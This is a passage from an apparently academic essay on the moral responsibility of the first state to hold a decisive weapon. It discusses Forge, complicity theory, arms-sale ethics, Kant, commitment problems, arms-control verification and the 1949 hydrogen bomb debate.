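A critic of premise 1 can say that governments know far too little. The philosophers Jai Galliott and John Forge argued about how much a weapon's maker must foresee in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021). One of Forge's examples is Paul Mauser, who designed a carbine in 1898. German infantry still carried it in the Second World War, and so did the Einsatzgruppen, the squads that shot at least a million innocent people in the Soviet Union. Forge does not hold Mauser responsible for those murders. He thinks a designer answers for particular killings only if she had reason to expect her weapon to appear in the conflict where they happened. (He is not quite consistent about this. Later in the exchange he counts Mikhail Kalashnikov among those responsible for the use of his rifle in East Germany in 1953, although Kalashnikov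 could not have known of it when he began his research in 1941.)

Foreseeing a risk takes less knowledge than foreseeing a particular event. A driver who runs red lights can foresee that he may hit someone without knowing whom. A government can know which rivals are likely to get a weapon and roughly what it would do to a city without knowing which city will be hit. Unlike Mauser, it can also ask intelligence services and scientists. The better forecasters of 1945 were roughly right about when the American nuclear monopoly would end. Premise 1 therefore seems to hold for the first decade or so after a weapon appears, but it is less certain for longer forecasts.

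### Forge's case against weapons research

Forge draws a much more radical conclusion from the same ignorance. He argues that nobody can justify designing a weapon if there is no way to tell how people will use it.

In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), Forge starts from the principle that it is wrong to harm people without justification, and the only justification he accepts is that the harm prevents at least as much harm as it causes. He adds what he calls the means principle, which says that a person who knowingly equips others to do unjustified harm also acts wrongly. This is his reply to a weapons designer who might object that she only does experiments and calculations and that nobody gets hurt in her laboratory. Since the purpose of a weapon is to kill people and destroy things, she can hardly claim she didn't know she was equipping others to do harm.

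She might then try to design something that could only do good, such as a purely defensive weapon. Forge thinks there is no such thing. In 1983 President Reagan presented his "Star Wars" missile defence as protection against a Soviet first strike. The Soviets feared that the United States could strike first and use the shield to shoot down whatever they fired back. Precision bombs can spare a hospital next to a bridge, but they also help an attacker who wants to hit the hospital. Even a deterrent can change its function. When the Cold War ended, the United States rearmed some of the cruise missiles that had deterred the Warsaw Pact and fired them in the Gulf Wars.

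If no weapon is good in itself, its justification has to come from the circumstances in which people use it. But designs outlast those circumstances, because anyone with the skills and materials can build the weapon again from the plans. Enthusiasts still build a catapult that Archimedes' side used at Syracuse in 212 BCE. Forge thinks Soviet factories were altogether justified in making T-34 tanks to fight the Germans, but Soviet forces later used tanks of the same design to put down the East German uprising in 1953 and the Hungarian revolution in 1956. A designer can't know all the ways people will use her design, so she can't have good reason to believe that every use will be just. She therefore can't supply the justification that the means principle demands, and she should not design the weapon.

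Forge has become more opposed to weapons research over time. Forge (2004), in *The Morality of weapons research*, allowed it if there was a strong assurance that people would use the results only as a just means in a just cause. In 2007 he advised scientists to do it only under an immediate threat of aggression. He said they should keep the patent, license it to the state until the danger passed, and then have any remaining weapons destroyed, though he conceded that this might be utopian. By 2021 he thought a moral person would never do weapons research. *The Real Costs of War* argues that even in wartime a weapons designer has no assurance that her government won't use her work for aggression, because states pursue only their own interests.

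Galliott objects that this reasoning would condemn all technology, since cars kill people too and their designers can't foresee every use. Forge reasonably answers that designers are responsible for an artefact's primary purpose, and that only weapons have killing as their primary purpose. Galliott also complains that Forge leaves no room for degrees of responsibility, although large groups develop modern weapons. Forge replies that blame comes in degrees even if responsibility does not.

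A more damaging objection is that Forge's view makes it wrong to arm against an aggressor. The Soviet Union could not have manufactured the T-34 without first designing it. If designing it was wrong, a defence that Forge himself calls justified depended on a wrong act. He says that if everyone accepted a ban on weapons there would be none, which he would welcome. But an aggressor would not keep the ban. Galliott makes a similar point about autonomous weapons, arguing that a ban would deny them to defenders who need them against an enemy's autonomous weapons. Forge's remaining reply is that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy. Perhaps a private scientist can say that, but it is odd for a government to say it to people it has undertaken to protect.

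Forge also seems to ask for more than his own principle requires. The principle weighs harm caused against harm prevented, and the T-34 easily passes that test because helping to stop Nazi Germany prevented far more harm than the tank caused in Budapest. People who act under uncertainty normally need only a reasonable expectation of doing more good than harm. A Soviet engineer in 1940 could have had one, even if, as Forge would say, the tank's designers could not have known the outcome in advance. Forge's case still supports a duty to weigh uses beyond the present emergency, which is all the present-duty view requires.

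A state is also better able than a lone designer to control who gets its weapon. It can classify plans, guard laboratories and refuse export licences, whereas Forge's idea that scientists might license their weapons and take them back sounds fanciful. A state therefore has less excuse than Kalashnikov for losing control of the design.

### When another government makes the choice

The intervening-agent objection challenges premise 2. An intervening agent is a person or state whose free choice comes between an earlier act and the harm that follows. According to the objection, if a rival government freely decides to destroy a city, that government alone is responsible for the deaths.

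Under Anglo-American criminal law, someone who hands a gun to a murderer does not commit the murder himself, because the murderer's free choice comes in between. But courts can still punish the supplier as an accomplice.

The moral theory of complicity describes this middle position in detail. Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed it in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They had mostly aid agencies in mind, so applying the theory to weapons is an extension. *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (Lepora and Goodin 2017), a short summary of the book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. It differs from joining in, which makes a person a full partner in the wrong, and it comes in degrees.

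The web essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for blame:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and knew both that she was contributing and that the act was wrong. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Contribution depends on factors such as how essential the help was, how close it was to the wrong in the causal chain and whether the helper could reverse it. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but has no responsibility in this sense, so she is not to blame. A helper who doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose may still be to blame, because only the second term drops out.

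A first holder normally falls into this last group. It doesn't want its rival to destroy a city, so the second term is zero. It acts voluntarily and with a fair idea of what may follow. Its contribution is usually small because it comes early in the chain, but destroying a city is so bad that even a small contribution may count for a lot. The formula has no units, so it can only help to rank cases. Selling the finished weapon ranks high, and proving that it works ranks low for any single rival, though the proof helps every rival at once.

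In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, James Christensen, a political philosopher at the University of Essex, argues that a state which arms a regime that kills its own citizens or attacks its neighbours facilitates those crimes and becomes complicit in them. The weapons give the regime tools of violence and strengthen it against dissidents and outsiders who might intervene. The sale also shows the regime that it can get cooperation without respecting basic rights. Christensen observes that if rebels start killing civilians, a state that has supported them with troops or aircraft can withdraw that support, but a state that has sent them weapons can't get the weapons back.

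Complicity requires somebody to have committed a wrong, so it does not cover everything in premise 2. A rival might use the weapon only to fight off an invader. Christensen (2018), in *Arming the Outlaws*, accepts that even an oppressive state may be a victim of aggression and that arming it may sometimes protect innocent people. A rival might also have an accident with its weapon. Nobody would have chosen that harm, so the intervening-agent objection has much less force. For deliberate attacks, the objection reduces a first holder's share of the blame, but it doesn't give the holder a reason to ignore them.

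### Causing a harm and hastening it

Another defence against premise 2 is that someone else would have built the weapon anyway. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen examines the arms dealer's version, which he calls the inconsequence argument. After Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the gas's origin immaterial because "They could buy CS gas from the US."

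Christensen thinks sellers rarely know enough to claim that their sale makes no difference. They would have to know what other suppliers were offering, how much of it, when and at what price. An extra seller may lower the price, so the buyer gets more weapons for its money. A seller that goes ahead also gives up any chance of persuading the others to refuse. Since people buy weapons to affect others, Christensen argues that an exporter should presume a sale makes a difference until it has evidence to the contrary. He faults an official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence, even if the official turns out to be right. A government that says its rivals would have built a weapon anyway should likewise have checked what they were doing before it went ahead.

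Even a true claim of this kind may not be enough. Christensen discusses Bernard Williams's story of Jim, a traveller who meets a soldier about to murder twenty villagers, and who is told that nineteen will be spared if he kills one himself. Many philosophers think Jim may do it, partly because that villager would die anyway. In Victor Tadros's variation, the soldier plans to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it for him. The villager is again no worse off, but it is surely wrong for Jim to accept. Christensen notes that Jim intends to kill, while an arms seller usually only foresees that its customers may.

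The comparison still helps distinguish building a weapon from selling it. A state that builds one because a hostile rival is close to finishing its own gains protection for its people, much like Jim in the original story. Selling the weapon abroad because a competitor would otherwise make the sale is closer to taking the jellybeans.

As with HMS Dreadnought, it also matters whether the state caused its rival to acquire the weapon or only made it happen sooner. A state can still be responsible for making it happen sooner, just as no court excuses a killing because the victim would have died eventually.

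Suppose the first holder's act leads a rival to test its weapon in year 7 instead of year 10. If the rival destroys a city in year 8, that attack would not have happened without the first holder's act. If it destroys one in year 30, the attack would probably have happened anyway. The three extra years could still matter after year 10, for example if the rival used them to build a larger arsenal or to pass the weapon to a third country that would never otherwise have had it. A state that hastens the spread of a weapon therefore contributes only to the harm done in the years it added and to any lasting effects of those years. If several countries were about to invent the weapon, that contribution could be very small, and the deferral view is then most plausible.

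Several governments can also use this excuse at once. If three countries each build a weapon because the other two would, each can truthfully say that it made no difference to whether the weapon was built. The philosopher John Gardner argues in *Complicity and causality* that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without making some difference to it. Lepora and Goodin also count a contribution that would have been necessary in only some of the ways the wrong could have happened, like that of a back-up assassin standing by in case the first one misses. Their view seems more sensible for the three countries, because otherwise they could together produce a disaster for which none of them was responsible.

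### Does the leader owe more than others?

Premise 3 depends on the state having a real alternative, and the leading state usually has more alternatives than anyone else. It can choose when to reveal the weapon, whom to tell and how closely to guard it. Does having more alternatives give it a special duty?

Galliott offers one reason to think so. Philosophers often say that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Galliott borrows from James Garvey the reverse idea that "can" sometimes implies "ought", at least where the money or power that lets someone fix a problem also helped to create it. More generally, he thinks that more power and resources bring a stronger obligation to take reasonable action. He was writing about arms companies and their engineers, but the description fits a state that leads in a weapon well, since the programme that gave it the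 lead also started the problem.

Galliott thinks capable and responsible people should stay in weapons design, where they can build in safeguards, because otherwise less reputable manufacturers will do the work. A leading state can use the same reasoning to justify staying ahead. Power seems to bring a duty to use it well, but that duty doesn't settle whether the state should slow down or speed up its weapons development.

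The leader has a stronger duty than its rivals when deciding how the world first learns of the weapon and whether to keep it secret, because only the leader can make those decisions. This duty weakens as its lead shrinks. One might object that basing a duty on ability punishes success, and that rivals who build the weapon later are just as free to refrain. Those rivals do have duties of their own, but they can't keep the weapon secret once the leader has revealed it.

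### A government's own citizens, and supreme emergency

Governments also have a special duty to their own people, which bears on premises 3 and 4. A citizen might say that she pays taxes and obeys the law in return for protection, and that her government has no right to sacrifice her life to save strangers in another decade.

Christensen considers this as a defence of American arms sales after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States supplied oppressive regimes that helped it against terrorism. He has four replies:

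- The sales may not make citizens safer, because arming a regime can increase the hostility of the groups that oppose it.
- People have a right to adequate security, which is less than the greatest possible security. A wealthy mother in a safe neighbourhood has no duty to hire a guard for her child, even if a guard would reduce the risk slightly.
- The government may have other ways to provide the same protection.
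- A duty to protect someone is a duty to do it by permissible means. A mother may not kill a stranger to get a heart for her dying child.

Christensen considers the fourth reply the most serious. It rests on a duty not to deprive anyone of security, wherever they live, so it also supports premise 4. The second and third replies are persuasive about peacetime arms exports but weaker when an enemy is bombing the country, because its citizens then lack adequate security and it may have no other options left. The heart example also involves killing someone directly, whereas a state that hastens a rival's weapon creates a risk of deaths that depends on what another government does. People ordinarily accept some risk to strangers for the sake of those close to them, so a special duty seems to let a government give its own citizens extra weight, but not to disregard foreigners entirely. Some of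 the future victims may also be its own citizens, as Franck and his colleagues warned.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer defends a near-absolute rule against deliberately killing civilians. His doctrine of supreme emergency allows a government to break that rule only when the danger is both imminent and extraordinary, such as conquest by a regime like Nazi Germany. He thinks such an emergency may have excused Britain's bombing of German cities while Britain fought almost alone, but not the much heavier bombing after 1942, when it had other ways to fight. He denies that the United States faced such an emergency against Japan in 1945. Even in a real emergency, he says, the victims keep their rights and the leaders who override those rights bear guilt.

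Other theorists also keep such exceptions narrow. According to *A Reply to McMahan*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan long held that killing people who are not legitimate targets could be justified as a lesser evil only when it would avert an unusual catastrophe of a kind that justified wars don't typically aim to avert.

A supreme emergency would defeat premise 3 for some decisions. If Germany had been a year from an atomic bomb in 1942, nobody could have expected an American government to hold back for fear of what other countries might do with one in 1955. The emergency would excuse building the weapon and perhaps using it, but not careless custody or selling it to a third country. The excuse also ends when the emergency does. Szilard had pressed for the bomb because he feared a German one, and once Germany was beaten, he and many of his colleagues thought the original reason for the project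 was gone.

### An invented example

Invented numbers make some of these disagreements clearer. Suppose a state can end a war by using a new weapon now and save S = 100,000 lives, after subtracting the people the weapon kills. Using it also reveals that it works and lets a rival acquire it d years sooner. In each of those extra years, the rival has a chance p of using the weapon, which would kill H = 5 million people. The expected number of deaths from the rival's earlier acquisition is then d × p × H.

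With p at 1 percent and d at one year, the expected deaths are 1 × 0.01 × 5 million = 50,000. This is half the number of lives saved, so the sum favours using the weapon. With d at three years, the expected deaths are 150,000, and the sum favours holding back. The break-even point is two years. Changing p has just as much effect:

| Yearly chance of use (p) | Expected deaths if d = 1 | Expected deaths if d = 3 |
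|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 2% | 100,000 | 300,000 |

A government knows least about d and p. Generals can estimate casualties from earlier battles, and physicists can estimate what a bomb does to a city, although both make large mistakes. To estimate d, a government has to know how fast a secret foreign programme is moving and how fast it would have moved otherwise. It has almost no evidence for estimating p, because the weapon is new and no rival has ever held it. An adviser probably could not tell whether p is 0.5 percent or 2 percent, but if d is three years, that is the difference between 75,000 deaths and 300,000.

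The sum also assumes that using the weapon has no effect after the date when the rival would have acquired it anyway. If first use raised the chance of later use by anyone by 0.1 percentage points a year for twenty years, it would add 0.001 × 20 × 5 million = 100,000 expected deaths, as many as the lives it saved. If it instead frightened governments into restraint, as Teller hoped, and lowered that chance by the same amount, it would save another 100,000 lives. Nobody could have measured an effect that small in advance, or been sure whether it would raise or lower the risk.

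Some of the moral disputes can be expressed as weights in the sum. When p is 1 percent and d is three years, someone who thinks a state is only half as responsible for deaths that another government chooses to inflict would count the 150,000 as 75,000 and favour use. Someone who gives fellow citizens double weight would also favour use, because the 100,000 lives saved would count as 200,000 if they were all citizens. When d is one year, neither weight changes the verdict, because the sum already favours use.

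None of this settles anything for people who reject such weighing. If it is wrong to kill civilians to save a larger number of other people, then using the weapon on a city is wrong even if d is zero and no rival ever gets it. On this view, the spread of the weapon can add to the case against such an attack but can never decide it. Spread still matters when a state builds, guards or sells the weapon, since doing so need not involve killing anyone.

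## The case for leaving the spread of weapons to later negotiation

A defender of deferral can respond to the invented example by arguing that a government so unsure of the future should act on what it knows and leave the rest to later negotiators, who will know more. This is one of five independent arguments for deferral.

### The present emergency

A state that loses a war may have no part in any later negotiation, and its people may not live to benefit from one. A government at war therefore has a reason to secure the state's survival first and deal with the spread of its weapon afterwards. This applies even when the danger falls short of what Walzer calls a supreme emergency, since ministers fighting any war have little time for problems ten years off.

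Immanuel Kant thought that some duties to the future could not wait, even during a war. The sixth preliminary article of his *Perpetual Peace* (1795) forbids a state at war to do anything that would make mutual confidence impossible afterwards, such as using assassins or poisoners, breaking the terms of a surrender, or inciting treason in the enemy state. He reasoned that if no trust survives, neither side can conclude a peace, and the war becomes one of extermination. He also thought that such methods, once used, would carry on into peacetime.

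Kant's *Perpetual Peace* lets governments delay the second, third and fourth of its preliminary articles, though not indefinitely, in case haste damages their aim. The third says that states shall abolish standing armies "in time". The sixth, which forbids acts of war that would make trust impossible in a later peace, must be obeyed at once, whatever the circumstances. Applied to the first state to hold a decisive weapon, this suggests that giving up the weapon can wait for an agreement, but a promise to negotiate later cannot excuse acts that would wreck the chance of one. The Franck Report made a similar point about a surprise atomic attack.

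The political scientist Thomas Doyle (2010) notes in *Kantian nonideal theory and nuclear proliferation* that the atomic bombing of Japan did not prevent a long peace between Japan and the United States. Japan had surrendered and was under occupation, though, so it had little choice about whom to trust, and the trust that mattered for controlling the bomb was the Soviet Union's. Still, the example shows that Kant was too quick to call the loss of confidence permanent. Even a temporary loss matters, however, if trust takes ten years to recover and the state has only four in which to negotiate.

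### Bargaining from strength

Byrnes failed in London, but his hope of using a monopoly as leverage may still be sound. A rival may see no reason to negotiate with a state that has nothing it fears or wants, and a state in the lead can offer to slow down or share in return for limits. Seeking an advantage through negotiation is also quite normal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as the three main purposes of arms control talks and finds that governments usually pursue several at once, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

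But a lead may be hard to turn into a lasting agreement. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argued that the absence of a world government does not by itself explain why states fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so some bargain should leave each of them better off. One obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot make a believable promise because it will later have a reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. A leader cannot credibly promise not to exploit its lead, so a follower won't agree to stay behind. Nor can the follower credibly promise to respect the old terms once it has caught up.

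In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell explains why this can end in violence. Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year for ten years. One has a decisive weapon for the first four years, then the other catches up and each can insist on 50 a year. If the leader fights at the start, it can secure 75 a year, or 750 in total, and the follower will be left with 10 a year, or 100. Both would do better with a permanent split of 80 to 20, which would give the leader 800 and the follower 200. But nobody can stop the follower from demanding 50 from year five. Even if the follower gave up everything for the first four years, the leader would receive only 4 × 100 + 6 × 50 = 700, which is less than the 750 it can secure by fighting at the start.

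The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Powell's condition that the shift in power must be large and rapid. If the lead lasted six years instead of four, the follower could offer up to 6 × 100 + 4 × 50 = 800, and a peaceful bargain would be possible. Powell finds the same mechanism in bargaining over anything that affects later bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Limits on a decisive weapon also affect later bargaining power, so the mechanism applies to negotiations over them.

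A short lead may tempt the state that holds it to use force, and it gives the rival a reason to sign an agreement, wait, and demand better terms later. This weakens the hope that strength will produce a settlement, but it doesn't show that an early offer would have done better, because a state that proposes limits as soon as it gets the weapon has the same trouble making its promises believable.

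According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro found that the commitment problem disappears if each side can fully observe the other's military investments. A state has no reason to try to overtake its rival if it knows the rival will see the attempt and respond. In principle, inspectors could keep each side informed of the other's investments.

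### Why states refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom let inspectors in because an inspection that would reveal cheating also exposes the state's defences. An inspector who checks that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base, and the inspecting side can't credibly promise to ignore what it learns.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. An agreement has to let the watching state see enough to deter cheating. Leaving out a discount for delay, the condition is:

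[q + m(1 − q)] × R ≥ q × G − c

Here q is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and m is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for keeping the agreement, G is what the cheat gains from having the weapon, and c is the cost of the programme. The cheat loses R if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known.

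Suppose q is 10 percent, R is 20 and c is 1. The other side must then have at least a 28 percent chance of detecting the programme if the weapon is worth 80, and at least a 67 percent chance if it is worth 150. A more decisive weapon therefore requires closer monitoring.

The agreement must also be safe for the state under inspection. If inspectors get too much access, their state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. If detection has to reach 67 percent but an attack becomes attractive above 50 percent, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger the two states could always agree, however tempting cheating was.

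Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three sets of negotiations, including those with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The most contested sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, whose job was both to hide weapons work and to keep him alive. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think full inspection would have prevented the 2003 war. This is their boldest claim, because it assumes that the United States would have left Saddam in power once satisfied about his weapons.

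Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could count battleships under construction, which made an agreement possible without inspectors. Checking on aircraft and soldiers would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

In Cold War talks on intermediate-range missiles between 1980 and 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. A second round from 1985 to 1987 succeeded after American officials proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment.

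This makes bargaining from strength look less promising. The state with the decisive weapon is best able to exploit what its inspectors find, so the follower has most to fear from inspection when the gap is widest. Coe and Vaynman did not test that, but it follows from their reasoning. Their findings are also evidence against the view that a leader could have settled matters early just by making a generous offer.

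### Limits on a weapon nobody understands yet

Negotiators who try to limit a new weapon may ban the wrong thing. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague prohibited dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because nobody knew how aircraft would develop. When the conference met again in 1907, France and Germany declined to renew the ban. Critics of early limits can argue that the ban expired before there were many aircraft to restrict. It can also be read as evidence that governments can agree to limit a weapon they don't yet understand if they set a date for revising the agreement.

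Whether waiting helps depends partly on how the technology changes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines efforts to control 24 military technologies, nearly all of them dual-use, with civilian as well as military applications. It compares them by how easily an observer could tell the military and civilian versions apart and how widely each technology was embedded in armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need closer access when the two versions look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread. Control is hardest when both are true, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

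| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: best prospects for limits | Warships: limits that states could check with their own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: limits with close inspection | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since the 1970s: almost no limits |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. States have still accepted inspectors in such plants, because the inspectors learn little there about tanks, aircraft or the rest of the economy.

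Waiting can make an agreement harder to reach, as happened with satellites. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what Soviet ones were for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections to verify the ban. During the 1970s satellites spread into ordinary military operations and commerce, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators at one point wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington regarded as a civilian vehicle. Relations between the superpowers also worsened in those years, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that the talks had already stalled over what counted as a weapon before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

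For long-range rockets, by contrast, waiting made control easier. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when the same boosters and launch sites served both warheads and space flights. In the early 1970s, the superpowers reached agreement without inspectors. One explanation is that military missiles by then stood in underground silos and looked quite different from space launchers, though Coe and Vaynman give more of the credit to better spy satellites.

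The other examples support deferral less. Biotechnology and drones also moved into the dead zone as they became cheaper and found more uses. The one major agreement covering either, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. A government that wants to wait for better understanding should therefore be able to explain why it expects the military version to become easier to recognise. If it expects the technology to spread through the civilian economy, it will probably lose the best chance of control by waiting.

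### Restraint when others do not comply

Restraint can endanger a state that practises it alone. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that Washington keeps to the terms and even the spirit of agreements long after its opponents have stopped, and that this can damage American security. Doyle describes a philosophical version of this argument, in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, which holds that moral obligations bind states only if they can reasonably expect others to keep them as well. On this view, because no power above states can provide that assurance, necessity overrides morality whenever a state's survival is in danger.

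A rival's bad behaviour, like a supreme emergency, doesn't excuse careless custody or sales to a third country. The leading state can also offer limits that take effect only while the rival keeps to them. NIPP objects to governments that fail to respond to cheating, and that is a reason to write better conditions and enforce them. But the Hobbesian claim does count against a promise not to build the weapon at all, if a hostile rival may be building one in secret.

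Doyle's answer is what he calls Kantian nonideal theory, an account of what duty requires when other people are not doing theirs. In his lectures on ethics, Kant permitted a lie to a criminal who is using force against you if you can't escape by staying silent, though he forbade private revenge. Doyle concludes that someone else's wrongdoing can allow you to do more in self-defence, but morality still binds you. On this view, necessity is a moral principle with limits. Kant tests those limits by asking whether you could will that everyone in the same position follow your rule.

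He applies the test to an imaginary state, Aspirant, that wants nuclear weapons because it fears an enemy called Rival. Both have signed a treaty that forbids Aspirant to acquire them. If Rival has credibly threatened Aspirant's existence and no nuclear-armed ally protects Aspirant, it may acquire them anyway. It may threaten Rival's military bases and carry out the threat, unless this would lead to attacks on cities or massive civilian deaths. Aspirant may bluff about attacking Rival's cities, but it must not intend to destroy them, even if Rival has destroyed one of Aspirant's.

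Doyle's case for permitting a nuclear bluff is weak. He concedes that a convincing threat frightens a whole population and makes trust harder to build, which the sixth article warns against. An officer who believes the bluff may also act on it. His account is an odd basis for slowing the spread of weapons, since several frightened states could each claim the same right to bluff.

Even so, by his reasoning, Aspirant is justified in arming partly because Rival threatened it. If the first state to hold the weapon uses its monopoly to threaten weaker states, it may therefore give them a good moral reason, as well as a strong motive, to get the weapon. It can't then blame the spread entirely on their bad behaviour.

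### Who gets a say

The last argument for deferral concerns authority. Other countries will have to live with the rules, so the leader arguably has no right to set them alone. Kant gives this some support, writing that each state is the judge of its own case, and that reason makes peace a direct duty, though nations can establish it only by a compact among themselves. A leader that designs limits alone and then presents them to the world could be accused of dictating terms, however good its intentions.

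This is a sound reason to negotiate, but it does little to justify waiting. Until talks begin, the leader alone decides whether to use the weapon, whom to sell it to and how fast to improve it, and some of those decisions will limit what negotiators can achieve. If other states deserve a say, they should have it before those decisions as well as after. The leader could consult them early, as Compton's panel advised in 1945, or at least avoid steps that a later agreement could not reverse.

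Later talks may also include the wrong people. States that have acquired the weapon by then will be hard to leave out, while countries likely to suffer from its use may have no seat. Whether holders can fairly set terms for non-holders is a further problem. Secrecy may excuse a government's failure to consult others before the first test or use, since consulting them would reveal that the weapon exists, but it hardly excuses silence for long afterwards.

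### How long a lead has to last

The argument from strength assumes that the leader will still be ahead when the agreement takes effect. Let L be the lead time, w the time a government waits before opening talks, n the time needed to negotiate and v the time needed to set up verification. Deferral keeps the lead's bargaining value only if:

w + n + v < L

If negotiation and verification together take longer than the lead, even starting on the first day is too late.

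The missile talks of the 1980s give a rough idea of n. The successful round took about two years, and the whole effort took seven if one counts from the start of the failed round in 1980. Assume a further year to set up verification. The latest date for opening talks is then as follows for two invented leads:

| Lead time | Talks take two years | Talks take seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | One year after getting the weapon | Four years before getting it |
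| Four months | Two years and eight months before getting it | Seven years and eight months before getting it |

With a four-year lead and quick talks, a government can deal with an emergency for almost a year and still negotiate from strength. It can't safely use the whole year, because it doesn't know exactly how long its lead will last. If the lead is really three years, it has no time to spare. In 1945, estimates of how long the American nuclear lead would last ranged from three years to twenty, and a government that planned on twenty would have waited far too long to negotiate. A government should therefore plan on a low estimate of its lead and a high estimate of the time needed for talks.

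A four-month lead leaves almost nothing to bargain with. The government would have to open talks long before it had the weapon, when it might not know whether the weapon would work. Otherwise it can rely only on measures that need no agreement, such as guarding the designs, refusing to export them and announcing rules for its own use. It can also prepare alone for later talks. Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensors and trusted outside monitors would make inspection less dangerous, and engineers can start developing a sensor before talks begin. Such work shortens v, and perhaps n, without giving up any of the lead.

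Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle, and a rival that expects to catch up soon may prefer to stall. Domestic political changes, which nobody can schedule, can also matter more than the length of a lead. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book of that name, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible.

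The condition also doesn't cover agreements between equals. The superpowers limited their long-range missiles in the 1970s, when their forces were roughly level, and Vaynman and Volpe report that many scholars consider parity essential. If those scholars are right, a government could drop the argument from strength and wait for its rival to catch up. That would avoid part of the commitment problem, since neither side would be asking the other to stay in second place. But the leader could no longer claim that its monopoly was helping it get a better settlement. Two states would have the weapon, along with the factories and armed services that depend on it, and the agreement would have to limit both arsenals, whereas an earlier agreement might have prevented the second.

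## Two bargains that were put off: the hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads

Under the timing condition for successful talks, the time for reaching an agreement lasts until a rival catches up. Two American decisions suggest that it can end sooner, when the leader itself tests or deploys the weapon. In 1949 and 1950 the Truman administration had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to make. Twenty years later the Nixon administration had to decide whether to seek a ban on missiles with several separately aimed warheads, which it was already testing. Each time, some advisers wanted to try for an agreement first, but the government went ahead with the weapon.

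### What the government's advisers agreed in 1949

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, and it can be far more powerful. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Teller, Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for an urgent programme to build one. The Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

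The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October that all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. They hoped the world could avoid the weapon "by one means or another" and were reluctant to see the United States take the initiative. The same report called for more atomic weapons for battlefield use and supported research on boosting, which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient, so the members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

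They also agreed that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once someone had found a way to ignite the fuel, adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, would make the explosion larger, limited only by the size of the bomb that the carrier could deliver. They expected one bomb to damage hundreds of square miles. But only a full test could show that a design worked, so no country could be confident that it had the weapon without setting off an explosion that others might detect.

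### Restraint by example or a conditional pledge

The members disagreed about what kind of promise the United States should make. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the Super. In their annex they argued that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage and that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". They thought the world would be better off without proof that such a bomb could work. They saw refusing to build it as "a unique opportunity of providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". If the Soviet Union built and used one anyway, they believed America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

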